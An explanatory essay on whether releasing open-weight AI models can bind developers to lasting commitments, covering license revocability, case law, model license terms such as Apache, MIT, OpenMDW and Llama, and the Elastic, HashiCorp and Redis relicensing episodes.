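# Whether open-weight model releases can bind developers to durable safety and access commitments

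## What an open-weight release hands over, and what counts as binding

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets users send requests to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, alter it and build products on it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to its developer survey used open models.

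People who depend on an open-weight model are affected by what its developer does next. The developer may put a stricter license on the next version, delete the files, stop fixing faults, or let the records of its safety tests disappear. Whether anything prevents this depends on what the developer promised and what holds it to that promise.

### One download from start to finish

In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then broadened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, Z.AI could still have decided not to.

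The rest of the example is invented. A company that makes software for clinics wants a model of this kind to draft medical notes. It downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope that stores weights and their documents. If the developer trains the model further next month, that produces a new checkpoint and leaves the company's copy unchanged. The documents include a model card, which describes the model's purpose, test results and safety features, and a license, which sets out what the company may do with the files. A permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0 allows almost any use. Other licenses are tighter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the license conditions on Meta's Llama models as restrictive.

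The company fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on the company's own sample notes, and then compresses it to fit its servers. It uploads this derivative model to the hub, where a second firm finds it and builds on it. Tse and colleagues report that limits on use do not reliably survive when people re-upload altered versions, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

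Six months later, a researcher finds that a certain phrasing gets the model to give dangerous dosing advice. With a closed model, the developer could fix the problem by correcting the one running copy. With open weights, it can publish a corrected checkpoint but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. The second firm may not know which model its product was derived from. Deleting the original from the hub would deter casual users but would not affect copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

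Most open-weight releases do not include the training data or the training code. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), a user cannot fully study or modify a model without them. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Initiative's definition of open source AI. So the clinic company can run and adjust its copy for as long as it likes, but it cannot repeat the original training, and it will probably have to wait for the developer to fix some faults.

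### Four things a developer might promise

A developer could promise to keep the weights available, which requires storing them, providing bandwidth for downloads and not deleting them. If the developer stops, any hub or university with a copy can host them instead.

A promise about usage terms covers both published checkpoints and later versions. For a published checkpoint, the developer only has to refrain from trying to revoke the permission. For later versions, the promise concerns licenses that do not exist yet, and to keep it the developer gives up whatever it could have earned from stricter ones.

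**Safety patches** are changes that a developer issues after release to correct harmful or insecure behavior, either in the weights or in the software around them. Someone has to receive reports, reproduce the fault, fix it, check that the fix has not broken something else, and publish it. This work repeats for every checkpoint still in use throughout the support period, the stated time during which the developer will provide fixes. Users then have to install the fix, which is also a burden. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge.

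The last of the four is **evaluation artifacts**, meaning anything a person needs to check a safety claim, such as the model card, test questions, scoring code, settings and logs. These are easy to store but harder to keep usable, because old scoring code may stop running on newer software. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, since later models may train on them and get inflated scores. A developer might therefore sensibly promise to keep some of the material available only to auditors.

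Much of this depends on whether the developer has already handed something over or still has to do something. Once a checkpoint is published under a license, users already hold the rights that the license grants. Patching a fault that nobody has found yet is future work that somebody will have to pay for.

### Three ways a promise can bind

From here on, a promise counts as binding if at least one of these is true: the developer cannot undo what it has done, someone can make the developer keep its word, or breaking the promise would leave the developer worse off than keeping it.

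The theory behind all three draws heavily on the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) studied tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

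A developer cannot reverse the publication of weights by buying off a third party, because no single person holds all the copies. Publication is more clearly irreversible than most such acts, but it commits the developer only to having published those particular files.

Enforcement, by contrast, leaves the developer free to break its word but lets someone else penalize it for doing so. Schelling remarked of corporations that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody lends to a company or signs a contract with it if they have no recourse when it defaults. For this to work, someone must be entitled to sue, a court must be willing to act, and the defendant must have money. Schelling used a contractor with no assets to pay damages as an example of a party that cannot promise convincingly, and a small AI company close to bankruptcy is in much the same position.

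Self-interest may still lead a developer to keep a promise that nobody can enforce in court. According to Schelling, many agreements hold only because both sides expect future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. But reputation can secure a promise only if others can see both the promise and the outcome. Users notice the same day when a developer deletes a checkpoint, but they may not notice for a year when it quietly puts fewer people on safety fixes. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) described the same problem inside merged firms, where one division promises to look after equipment that another now owns. He observed that lapses in care come to light late and are hard to prove.

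Schelling had two partial remedies. One is to word the promise around something people can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman for sales rather than effort. A developer could likewise replace a promise of "ongoing support" with a promise to answer every fault report within thirty days, which outsiders can check. The other is to divide a large promise into small ones, so that each side risks little at a time and a record of good faith builds up. Quarterly patches would do this better than a single five-year pledge.

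### Why a developer might want to be bound

According to economic theory, a party can benefit from limiting its own future choices. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished credible threats, which belong to conflict, from credible commitments, which support exchange. Both tend to appear where someone has made a specialized, irreversible investment. The clinic company's months of fine-tuning are such an investment, since most of the work is lost if the company has to move to another model.

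*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) uses a simple model to show how a commitment can benefit the party that makes it. A supplier must first sink money into special equipment and then spend more to make the item. The buyer learns only later what the item is worth to him, and may cancel. In an example with invented numbers, the equipment costs 15, production costs 20, and the item's eventual value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer instead agrees to pay the supplier 15 on cancelling, the supplier can break even at a price of 35. The buyer then cancels only a fifth of the time, and his expected gain rises from 12.5 to 17. Williamson called the forfeit a hostage. A developer that could abandon its users is in the buyer's position,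 and a believable forfeit might attract users who would otherwise stay away.

Hostages have problems too. The party that would collect the hostage may contrive a breach to do so, and no contract can cover everything the two sides will later need to adjust.

Another way to reassure customers is to give up the power to exploit them. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models a monopolist whose customers must pay setup costs before they can use its product. Once they have paid, the monopolist is tempted to raise prices, and customers who expect this hold back. The monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later if setup costs are large, but it can typically do as well without that commitment if they are small.

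Chip makers did something close to this by licensing a second supplier, or second source. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor*, Intel veterans recall giving the technology for the 8085 chip to a competitor because customers wanted a second source that used exactly the same design. The chip eventually had about a dozen second sources. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits* recounts that once Intel's design had become the standard for personal computers, the company refused to license it or to renew existing licenses. An open-weight release resembles second-sourcing in that any host with the hardware can serve the checkpoint, so the developer cannot exploit its users' dependence on that version. As with second-sourcing, the release probably does not commit the developer to offering the next version on the same terms.

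### When breaking the promise pays

For promises that the developer is still able to break, a rough condition sums up the last two ways of binding. A developer that looks only at costs will break its promise when

**K > qD + R**

K is the cost of keeping the promise from today on, including any income the developer forgoes. q is the chance that someone enforces the promise, and D is what the developer loses if that happens. R is the business and reputation the developer loses by breaking the promise, whether or not anyone sues. This includes users who leave for a fork, which is an independent continuation of the project from its last openly licensed version.

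The figures in this table are invented.

| | Keep an old checkpoint online for five years | Supply safety patches for five years |
|---|---|---|
| K, cost of keeping the promise | $20,000 | $6,000,000 |
| q, chance of enforcement | 5% | 10% |
| D, loss if enforced | $100,000 | $5,000,000 |
| qD | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| R, lost business and reputation | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| qD + R | $205,000 | $2,500,000 |
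| Outcome | Developer keeps the promise | Developer breaks the promise |

The checkpoint stays up because hosting it is cheap, and the threat of a lawsuit has little effect. The patches cost $1.2 million a year for a small team and its computing time, far more than the developer would expect to lose by stopping them. Enforcement alone would change the outcome only if q rose from 10% to 80%.

The developer can also redo this calculation every year. Suppose R is $7 million at launch, when the model is new and closely watched. The developer then keeps its promise, because R + qD is $7.5 million and the work costs $6 million. After three years the remaining work costs $2.4 million, but most users have moved to newer models and R has fallen to $1 million. With qD still at $500,000, the developer now does better by stopping, even though it may have been sincere at launch. Users still running the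 old model lose out.

Promises that are cheap to keep can also fail if K rises sharply. A legal claim over the training data could raise the cost of hosting the old checkpoint far above $205,000. If the checkpoint turns out to be dangerous, R could fall below zero, because taking the files down would improve the developer's reputation.

None of these quantities is easy to measure, R is the hardest, and companies do not always weigh them. Williamson thought that most people do what they say most of the time without asking whether it benefits them. He was interested in the exceptions, when circumstances change and the stakes are high, and the inequality is also most useful in those cases.

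### The argument that release itself binds

One can argue that a developer need not promise anything further, because the release already does the binding:

1. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.
2. The developer cannot withdraw the license that came with them.
3. So users' access to the model is secure.
4. So the model's safety upkeep is secure too.

The first premise is strong. Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible, and Tse and colleagues call them "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The premise holds only if somebody kept a copy, which is a safe assumption for a popular model but less safe for a checkpoint that few people downloaded.

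Whether the second premise holds is a legal question that depends on the license's wording and on the country. Even a license that the developer cannot withdraw at will may end for a user who breaks its conditions.

If both premises hold, the third step follows for anyone who has or can find a copy and has the hardware to run it, but only for that checkpoint.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Access concerns files that already exist, but upkeep is future work, so the argument must also assume that someone with a copy will be able and willing to do that work, and that users will install the result. In its favor, outsiders can examine open weights, find faults and train corrections, and Tse and colleagues cite scholarship which holds that flaws in open models surface and get fixed sooner. They add that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.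 Those people also usually have to work without the original training data and code. And if the first premise is true, nobody can recall faulty copies, so the clinic software may go on giving bad dosing advice long after a corrected checkpoint is available.

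## Whether a license already granted can be taken back

By default, American law lets a developer withdraw a license, whereas the argument that release alone binds the developer assumes it cannot. A license is permission to do something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. If the owner received nothing for it, lawyers call it a bare license, and the owner may revoke it at will, meaning at any time and for any reason. For example, a landowner who lets neighbors cross a field for free can later tell them to stop.

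The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, accepts that general rule but adds that permissions for open software nearly always come about through contracts. Someone who has given something under a contract cannot take it back at will unless the other side breaks the contract first. Whether a developer can revoke a license for free weights therefore depends largely on whether the person who downloads them has made a contract with the developer. In American law, a contract usually requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets.

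### What a user gives in return

The question is easiest when the user paid. The Ninth Circuit's *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon* (2008) concerned Kevin Gagnon, a contractor who wrote six custom programs for a marketing company. The company paid him more than $2 million over four years, including $250,000 for software development and computer classes, but their services contract contained nothing about a license. In September 2003, as the relationship was ending, Gagnon demanded $1.75 million for continued use of the programs. The next month he told the company to remove them.

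The court held that Gagnon's conduct had given the company an unlimited license to keep, use and modify the programs, and that this license was irrevocable because the company had paid consideration. The judges reasoned that the contract would be illusory if the grantor could cancel a paid license at will. They also judged Gagnon's intent by how he acted when he wrote and delivered the programs, so his later objections came too late. A developer that publishes weights under an open license and regrets it a year later would have much the same difficulty withdrawing the license.

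But people who download open weights usually pay nothing, so they need some other form of consideration. *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a Federal Circuit decision from the same year, offers one. Robert Jacobsen distributed free software for model railroads under the Artistic License, and Matthew Katzer copied some of the files. Katzer did not describe his changes or include the licensing information, although the license required both (Stanford CIS, 2008). A district court refused Jacobsen an injunction because it saw at most a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit vacated that decision, holding that the requirements were conditions on the permission, so copying without meeting them could infringe copyright. The court then sent the case back for findings on how likely Jacobsen was to win, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability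 of Open Source License* (2008).

Nobody in *Jacobsen* had tried to revoke a license, and the court did not decide whether anyone could. But its remark about what Jacobsen got from the arrangement helps users. In a passage that Patently-O (2008) reproduces, the judges wrote that a choice to take consideration in the form of compliance, rather than a fee, "is entitled to no less legal recognition". Combined with *Gagnon*, this remark implies that a user who complies with an open license has given consideration, which makes the license irrevocable.

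This inference is sensible but not certain. The Federal Circuit was applying the Ninth Circuit's law, and its reading does not bind the Ninth Circuit. Permissive licenses also require very little. MIT requires people who pass on copies to include the copyright notice and the license text. A clinic that only runs the model on its own server never has to do even that, so it is hard to say what the developer received from it. That matters because courts do ask whether there was any consideration, though they seldom ask whether it was generous. The legal theory is also unsettled. *Gagnon* relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case about special effects for a film. *Implied Copyright Licenses* (2014), a law professor's study, says that case raised but did not really answer the question of what kind of thing an implied license is.

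A user who gave nothing in return may still be able to argue that it relied on the license. Under the doctrine of equitable estoppel, a court can stop someone from withdrawing a permission on which another person has reasonably acted. *A post about SqueakL*, a message to a programming mailing list, gives the example of Jim, who assumes that his license to a program will last, hires a few people and buys machines. The post suggests that most states would have grounds to bar revocation if the grantor could have expected this. The clinic company's months of fine-tuning look like reliance of this kind. Someone who downloads the model the day after the developer announces a revocation has no such claim. Each user might also have to prove its own case under its own state's law.

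### Licenses with and without the word "irrevocable"

Drafters can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating that the license is irrevocable. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license, while the MIT license grants permission "free of charge" and does not mention revocation.

Mitchell thinks an MIT grant is hard, perhaps practically impossible, to take back, partly because of contract law and partly because nobody can track down every copy of a program circulating with the old license text. People who read that text can justifiably conclude that they may pass the program on. He reports that colleagues who know the field have shared his view whenever he has discussed it with them.

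He questions how long the practical obstacle will last, since software distribution has become more centralized, which could make a revocation easier to carry out. He also wonders whether a big company will someday send a competitor a revocation notice just to force a delay. Both worries are stronger for weights. Most people get them from a few hubs, and the largest checkpoints are too big for casual users to store. A company that offers a model as a paid service is also easy to find and has a lot to lose from a few months of legal doubt.

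A developer can safely add a license to an old release. Mitchell points out that when projects also put their old GPLv2 releases under GPLv3, the GPLv2 terms remained available and users could choose either license. If the developer of an MIT checkpoint later reposts the same files under stricter terms, people who have the MIT copy can ignore the new terms. No common open license contains a promise about the developer's future work, including its next model.

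In 2025 Jean-Sebastien Carle asked the Open Source Initiative to approve an "Irrevocable MIT License". Its main clause states that the permissions are irrevocable and that the software stays under the same terms forever. Berkus quoted the clause and asked whether a license can actually do this (Berkus, 2025, *License Review Submission*). The lawyer McCoy Smith replied that making a license irrevocable is fine and that many approved licenses already do so (Smith, 2025, *License Review Submission*).

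Another clause got a worse reception. It barred anyone from removing the software from public repositories just to limit access to earlier versions. The lawyer Pamela Chestek asked what would happen if someone had to take the software down for security reasons, and she objected to making anyone maintain a copy forever.

### The Open Game License

Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, made the best-known attempt to pull back an open license. In 2000 it released the Open Game License so that other companies could build products on the game's rules. Version 1.0a granted a "perpetual" license, meaning one with no set end date, but it did not include the word "irrevocable".

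In January 2023 the news site io9 reported on a leaked draft of a replacement license. The draft would have charged the largest publishers royalties on revenue above $750,000 a year, and it called version 1.0a "no longer an authorized license agreement". This wording was aimed at a clause in the old license that let publishers use "any authorized version" of its terms. Wizards evidently took the clause to mean that it could withdraw authorization from a version it no longer liked.

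The publishers probably had the stronger legal argument. The old text said the grant was made in consideration for the user's agreement to the license, which brings it close to *Gagnon*. It named one ground for termination, a breach that the user failed to cure within 30 days. Wizards had also told publishers for years, in its published FAQ, that they could keep using an earlier version if they disliked a new one, and companies had built their businesses on that assurance. But Wizards could point to the absence of the word "irrevocable" and to the word "authorized", and a small publisher would have had to pay lawyers to find out whether that was enough.

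The dispute ended without a court ruling. Customers cancelled subscriptions to Wizards' online service, and the rival publisher Paizo announced plans for an irrevocable license that no single company would control. Wizards responded with a second draft, which would have left existing products alone but closed version 1.0a to new ones. More than 15,000 people replied to the company's survey, most of them against the change. On January 27 the company dropped the plan, left version 1.0a in place, and released the core rules document under a Creative Commons license that is expressly irrevocable.

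In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the loss of business (R) decided the outcome, and nobody tested the chance of enforcement (q). This is somewhat reassuring for users of a popular model from a company with many paying customers. But a developer that is closing down, or whose paying customers do not care about its open models, has much less to lose from trying the same thing.

### How an irrevocable license can still end

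A user who breaks the conditions can still lose the permission. After *Jacobsen*, copying without meeting a condition risks an infringement claim and an injunction, whereas breaking an ordinary promise usually leads only to damages. The severity depends on the license's wording. Under version 2 of the GPL, a violation ends the user's rights automatically. Version 3 restores them for a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice. Both versions also protect people who received copies from the violator, so the clinic company's breach of such a license would not by itself end the second firm's rights.

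Under 17 USC 203, authors or their heirs can terminate a US copyright license 35 years after granting it, even if they agreed never to. They have a five-year window and must give at least two years' notice. For a checkpoint released in 2026, the earliest date would normally be 2061, when hardly anyone is likely to be running it. Section 203 also excludes works made for hire, which include what employees create as part of their jobs, so nearly every model from a company is probably exempt. A hobbyist's model could in principle be covered. Even then, people could keep using derivative works they had made before the termination, though they could not make new ones under the old license.

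Bankruptcy is a more realistic danger, since AI companies do fail. A bankrupt company may reject contracts under which both sides still have substantial duties. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt licensor do this to a company that depended on its technology, cutting off that company's access. Congress responded in 1988 with 11 USC 365(n), which lets a licensee keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood when the bankruptcy case began. A licensee that does so must keep paying any royalties due and gives up the right to make the licensor perform the rest of the contract.

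If the clinic company had paid the developer for a license and five years of safety patches, and the developer went bankrupt in the second year, the company could keep running its checkpoint. It could not demand the remaining patches, and would have to seek compensation alongside the other creditors from whatever money was left. A user with only a free public license is in a similar position, although the developer may owe so little under such a license that there is no contract to reject.

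Section 365(n) covers only certain kinds of intellectual property, including patents, trade secrets and copyrighted works. If weights are none of these, the section may not apply. The Supreme Court largely filled that gap in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a case about trademarks, which the section does not cover. It held that a bankrupt company that rejects a license breaches the contract but does not revoke the rights it already granted.

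A license that a developer calls irrevocable is not equally irrevocable in every country. German contracts, for example, do not need consideration, so a German court would not have to find that the user gave something in return. In 2004 a Munich court enforced the GPL against a company that distributed software without following its terms, and treated the company's rights as having ended automatically with the breach. However, German law also lets either party to a continuing contract end it for a compelling reason, and the parties cannot waive that right. An author can also recall a license if the work no longer reflects the author's convictions and the author can no longer reasonably be expected to tolerate its use, but must compensate the user. It is uncertain how either rule would apply to weights released free to the whole world.

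### Whether copyright covers weights at all

Everything so far assumes that the developer owns a right in the weights, which is doubtful. In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone does not qualify a work for copyright, and it refused to protect an ordinary alphabetical phone directory. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work.

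A developer would reply that its engineers choose the training data, network design and training settings, and that these choices shape the result much as a photographer's choices shape a picture. But an algorithm sets the weights themselves, adjusting billions of numbers until the model's errors shrink, and the engineers could not say what most of those numbers express. The argument against protection seems stronger, but the question is open. It concerns only the weights, since the program code and documents in a release usually have human authors.

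Other rights do not clearly protect the weights. The European Union gives database makers a separate right, but the EU's highest court has held that it depends on investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training creates the weights. Trade secret law no longer protects the weights once the developer has published them. If the developer has patents, they may cover a method of training or running a model.

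If no right covers the weights, users never needed permission to copy them. Revoking the license then takes nothing away, and users' access is more secure than any license could make it. But the developer's restrictions also lose most of their force. The *Jacobsen* remedy depends on copyright infringement, so without copyright the developer can rely only on contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court enforced license terms on a database of phone listings that it assumed copyright did not cover, so a contract can restrict the person who agreed to it. The judges noted, however, that someone who found a copy on the street would not be bound. A firm that downloads a re-uploaded model from a stranger's page without agreeing to the original terms may be in that position. A ban on weapons research or medical use would then fail in roughly the cases where a developer most wants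 it to apply.

The *OpenMDW License Agreement*, which the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models, deals with this uncertainty by licensing whatever the developer puts in the release, under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that may exist in it. The Linux Foundation's Mike Dolan (2026) explained in *For Approval* that older open licenses were mostly written for software and may not clearly cover parameters or data.

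A license cannot grant rights that the developer never had. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized, while the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. If other courts follow Munich, a songwriter might be able to stop people from distributing an open checkpoint even if its license permits distribution. The OpenMDW license makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights.

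### Grant and termination clauses in model licenses

Model licenses differ widely in how firmly they grant permission. The NVIDIA row describes a 2025 text.

| License | Wording on how long the permission lasts | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" | A patent suit over the work ends the patent license only |
| MIT | None | No stated ground |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | None | An unprovoked suit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright; the grant also depends on compliance |
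| NVIDIA Open Model License | "Perpetual", but "revocable" on listed grounds | A copyright or patent suit over the model; removing safety guardrails without a suitable replacement |
| Llama 3.2 | Lasts until terminated under the agreement | Breach, or an intellectual property suit over the model or its outputs |
| Apple's research model license | "Revocable" | On its face, Apple's decision, as well as breach |
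| FLUX.1 [dev] | "Revocable" | On its face, the developer's decision, as well as breach |

Apple's license and Black Forest Labs' license for its image model FLUX.1 [dev] give users the least protection. Apple limits use to research, and Black Forest Labs limits it to non-commercial purposes. The *Gagnon* decision would probably not help these users, because Gagnon had reserved no power to cancel, whereas these users agreed in writing that the developer could cancel. They would also find it hard to argue that they reasonably relied on the permission lasting.

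NVIDIA's text, however, tied the word "revocable" to a section with specific grounds, so it did not allow revocation at will. A Chinese license from the OpenAtom foundation, included in ScanCode LicenseDB, calls its grant irrevocable except in the cases listed in another clause. Users of either license have to read the exceptions to know when it can be revoked. Another provision in NVIDIA's text matters more than the word "revocable". NVIDIA could update the agreement to meet legal requirements, and users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model, including copies they already had.

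Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) does not describe its grant as "perpetual" or "irrevocable". The agreement lasts until it is terminated under its own terms, which let Meta terminate for breach, so Meta would have trouble arguing that it can also terminate without cause. But users can breach the license in many ways because it comes with an acceptable use policy, and they must delete the model if their license ends. Users of an MIT-licensed checkpoint face almost none of these conditions, even though the MIT license does not address revocation either.

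Meta has since moved to a different license, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement doesn't specify how long that permission lasts or what would end it, which a company should find out before building a product on the model. Meta could have used OpenMDW, a standard license. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) names Meta among the companies that collaborated on it.

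Other developers have adopted OpenMDW. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA would use version 1.1 for future releases in four of its model families, and Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models under it by August. He also reported that Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to the license. By Mitchell's reasoning, anyone who downloaded the Trinity models before the change can keep relying on their original permission.

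OpenMDW's text omits "irrevocable", which is odd because lawyers drafted it decades after Apache 2.0 included the word. Without that word, a user would have to rely on the arguments that protect MIT users, though OpenMDW's text supports them somewhat better. Anyone who exercises the rights thereby accepts the agreement, which points to a contract. The text also names a specific event that ends the grant, which suggests that the developer cannot end it at will.

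The clause about lawsuits has been more controversial. Under version 1.0, a user lost the license by suing over patents, and version 1.1 extended this to copyright suits. For example, a medical publisher that runs the model in its own search product might come to believe that the weights contain its textbooks. It could sue, but it would lose its license to the weights if it claimed that the weights themselves infringe. A claim only about particular outputs would not end the license.

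Dolan defended the change by arguing that nobody should rely on a license to materials while telling a court that those materials are unlawful. He also argued that model developers are far more likely to face copyright suits than patent suits, so a clause limited to patents would miss the main threat. Another contributor to the *For Approval* discussion, who had worked at IBM, compared the situation to that of SCO, a software company that attacked the Linux kernel in court while still distributing it. Several reviewers at the Open Source Initiative were not persuaded. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, proposed considering version 1.0 instead and returning to the copyright clause once the law on training with copyrighted works is more settled.

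The clause has no effect on users who never sue. It discourages lawsuits over training data by users whose products depend on the model, because suing could end their license.

Safety is one reason to let developers keep some power to revoke a license. If researchers discovered that a checkpoint gave dangerous dosing advice, revoking the license would give hosts and hospitals a legal reason to stop running it, which a warning might not. People who ignore licenses would keep using it, and they may well be the ones the developer worries about most. Honest users also could not tell in advance whether the developer would use the power to protect patients or to get rid of a competitor. A better clause would make the license irrevocable except after something outsiders can check, such as an independent evaluator's finding of a specific danger.

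## How software companies changed the license on later versions

An irrevocable license covers only the version it came with. Software companies have had longer than AI developers to take advantage of this, and several changed the license on later versions after publicly promising never to.

"Relicensing" can mean putting new terms on future versions only (going-forward relicensing) or also changing the terms on versions people already have (retroactive relicensing). Wizards of the Coast attempted retroactive relicensing with the Open Game License, but the best-known software disputes concern future versions only. *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach* (Mitchell 2023) pointed out that old releases from HashiCorp, Elastic and MongoDB remained available on open terms, and that nobody at those companies claimed otherwise.

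A copyright owner can change the license on later versions because licensing the software to users doesn't take away the owner's own rights. Suppose a company publishes a database program with 100 source files under Apache 2.0. For version 2, it rewrites 20 of the files to fix bugs and puts all 100 under a stricter license. Anyone can still use the 80 unchanged files from version 1 under Apache 2.0, but the 20 rewritten files are available only under the stricter license.

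### How one company gets the power to change the terms

Most projects also include code from outsiders, who own what they wrote. The company needs their permission to put that code under new terms, which it often gets through a contributor license agreement (CLA) that people sign before the company accepts their code. HashiCorp's *Contributor License Agreement* gives the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to reproduce, adapt and sublicense each contribution. Contributors still own their code and can use it elsewhere. The legal terms do not require HashiCorp to keep its own license open in return.

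A company can change the license on later versions without a contributor license agreement (CLA) if outsiders contribute under a permissive license such as BSD, because that license lets anyone include the code in a product with stricter terms. Redis probably relied on this for its database, since it began requiring a CLA from contributors in the same announcement that changed the license.

A company that accepts copyleft contributions without a contributor license agreement (CLA) must follow the copyleft terms like everyone else, which Mitchell calls "locking the project open". His example is Linux. Edge (2023) explains in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* that tens of thousands of contributors hold the copyrights in Linux, so nobody could realistically get them all to agree to a new license. Terraform also had a copyleft license, the Mozilla Public License (MPL), but HashiCorp's CLA let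 the company change it without asking every contributor.

### Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all wanted to stop other firms from selling their software as a hosted service without paying. The Server Side Public License, which MongoDB wrote, allows such a service only if the provider publishes the source code of everything it uses to run the service, including monitoring and backup tools. The Elastic License and the Redis Source Available License restrict hosted services directly. HashiCorp's version of the Business Source License allows production use except in products that compete with HashiCorp's own. None of these licenses meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

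The dates of the changes and forks in this table come from Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old license | Apache 2.0 | MPL 2.0 | BSD |
| New license | SSPL or Elastic License | BSL | RSAL or SSPL |
| Date of change | February 3, 2021 | August 10, 2023 | March 20, 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch, April 12, 2021 | OpenTofu, August 25, 2023 | Valkey, March 28, 2024 |
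| Days from change to fork | 68 | 15 | 8 |
| Later open license | AGPL as an option, 2024 | Each version becomes MPL 2.0 after four years | AGPL as an option, 2025 |

**Elasticsearch** searches large collections of documents and computer logs. In Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), its founder Shay Banon wrote "We will remain an open source company" and said that existing Apache 2.0 code would keep its license. Elastic went further on another page that spring. According to AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, Elastic wrote that it had not changed the license of any Apache 2.0 code in Elasticsearch, Kibana, Beats or Logstash, "and we never will". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was the rival Elastic had most in mind, so it had a strong motive to look for such statements. It reports that Elastic later added a footnote to the page saying that circumstances had changed.

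In 2021 Elastic changed the license on later versions of Elasticsearch and Kibana, two of the four products whose Apache-licensed code it had promised not to relicense. Elastic could argue that it kept its promise, because the code it had already released stayed under the Apache license. But on that reading, the promise gave users nothing beyond what the license already gave them, and people outside the company had taken it to mean more. InfoQ (2021) quotes Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of the database company Percona, who called the promise an important factor for many contributors.

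In *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Elastic said it changed the license because cloud providers sold its products as a service without contributing back, which diverted money that would have paid for development. It also complained of trademark misuse. About a week after Elastic announced the change, AWS announced a fork based on version 7.10, the last under Apache 2.0.

In August 2024, Elastic added the AGPL as a third license option for the source code. The AGPL is an open copyleft license whose duties extend to people who offer a modified program over a network. According to Elastic's *FAQ on Software Licensing*, the ready-made downloads stayed under the Elastic License.

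HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. HashiCorp had earlier said, in *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions*, that it was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes" and was committed to keeping each project under the same license, which for most was the Mozilla Public License. This assurance covered all its open source software and had no end date. The same post introduced the contributor license agreement (CLA) that let HashiCorp change those licenses.

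LWN's *HashiCorp's license change* (2023) reports that the page with HashiCorp's contributor license agreement once gave its purpose as "to ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". HashiCorp later changed the end of that sentence to "source code-available licenses". One LWN reader argued that the company had kept the benefits of the agreement without fulfilling its own part. An obvious weakness in that argument is that the assurance was in the introduction, not in the legal terms, which Edge notes stayed the same.

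HashiCorp's license change covered Terraform and seven other products, according to its press release (2023). In its announcement, HashiCorp blamed vendors that profited from its work "without providing material contributions back". Co-founder Armon Dadgar said in Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door* that asking the vendors politely was unlikely to change their behavior.

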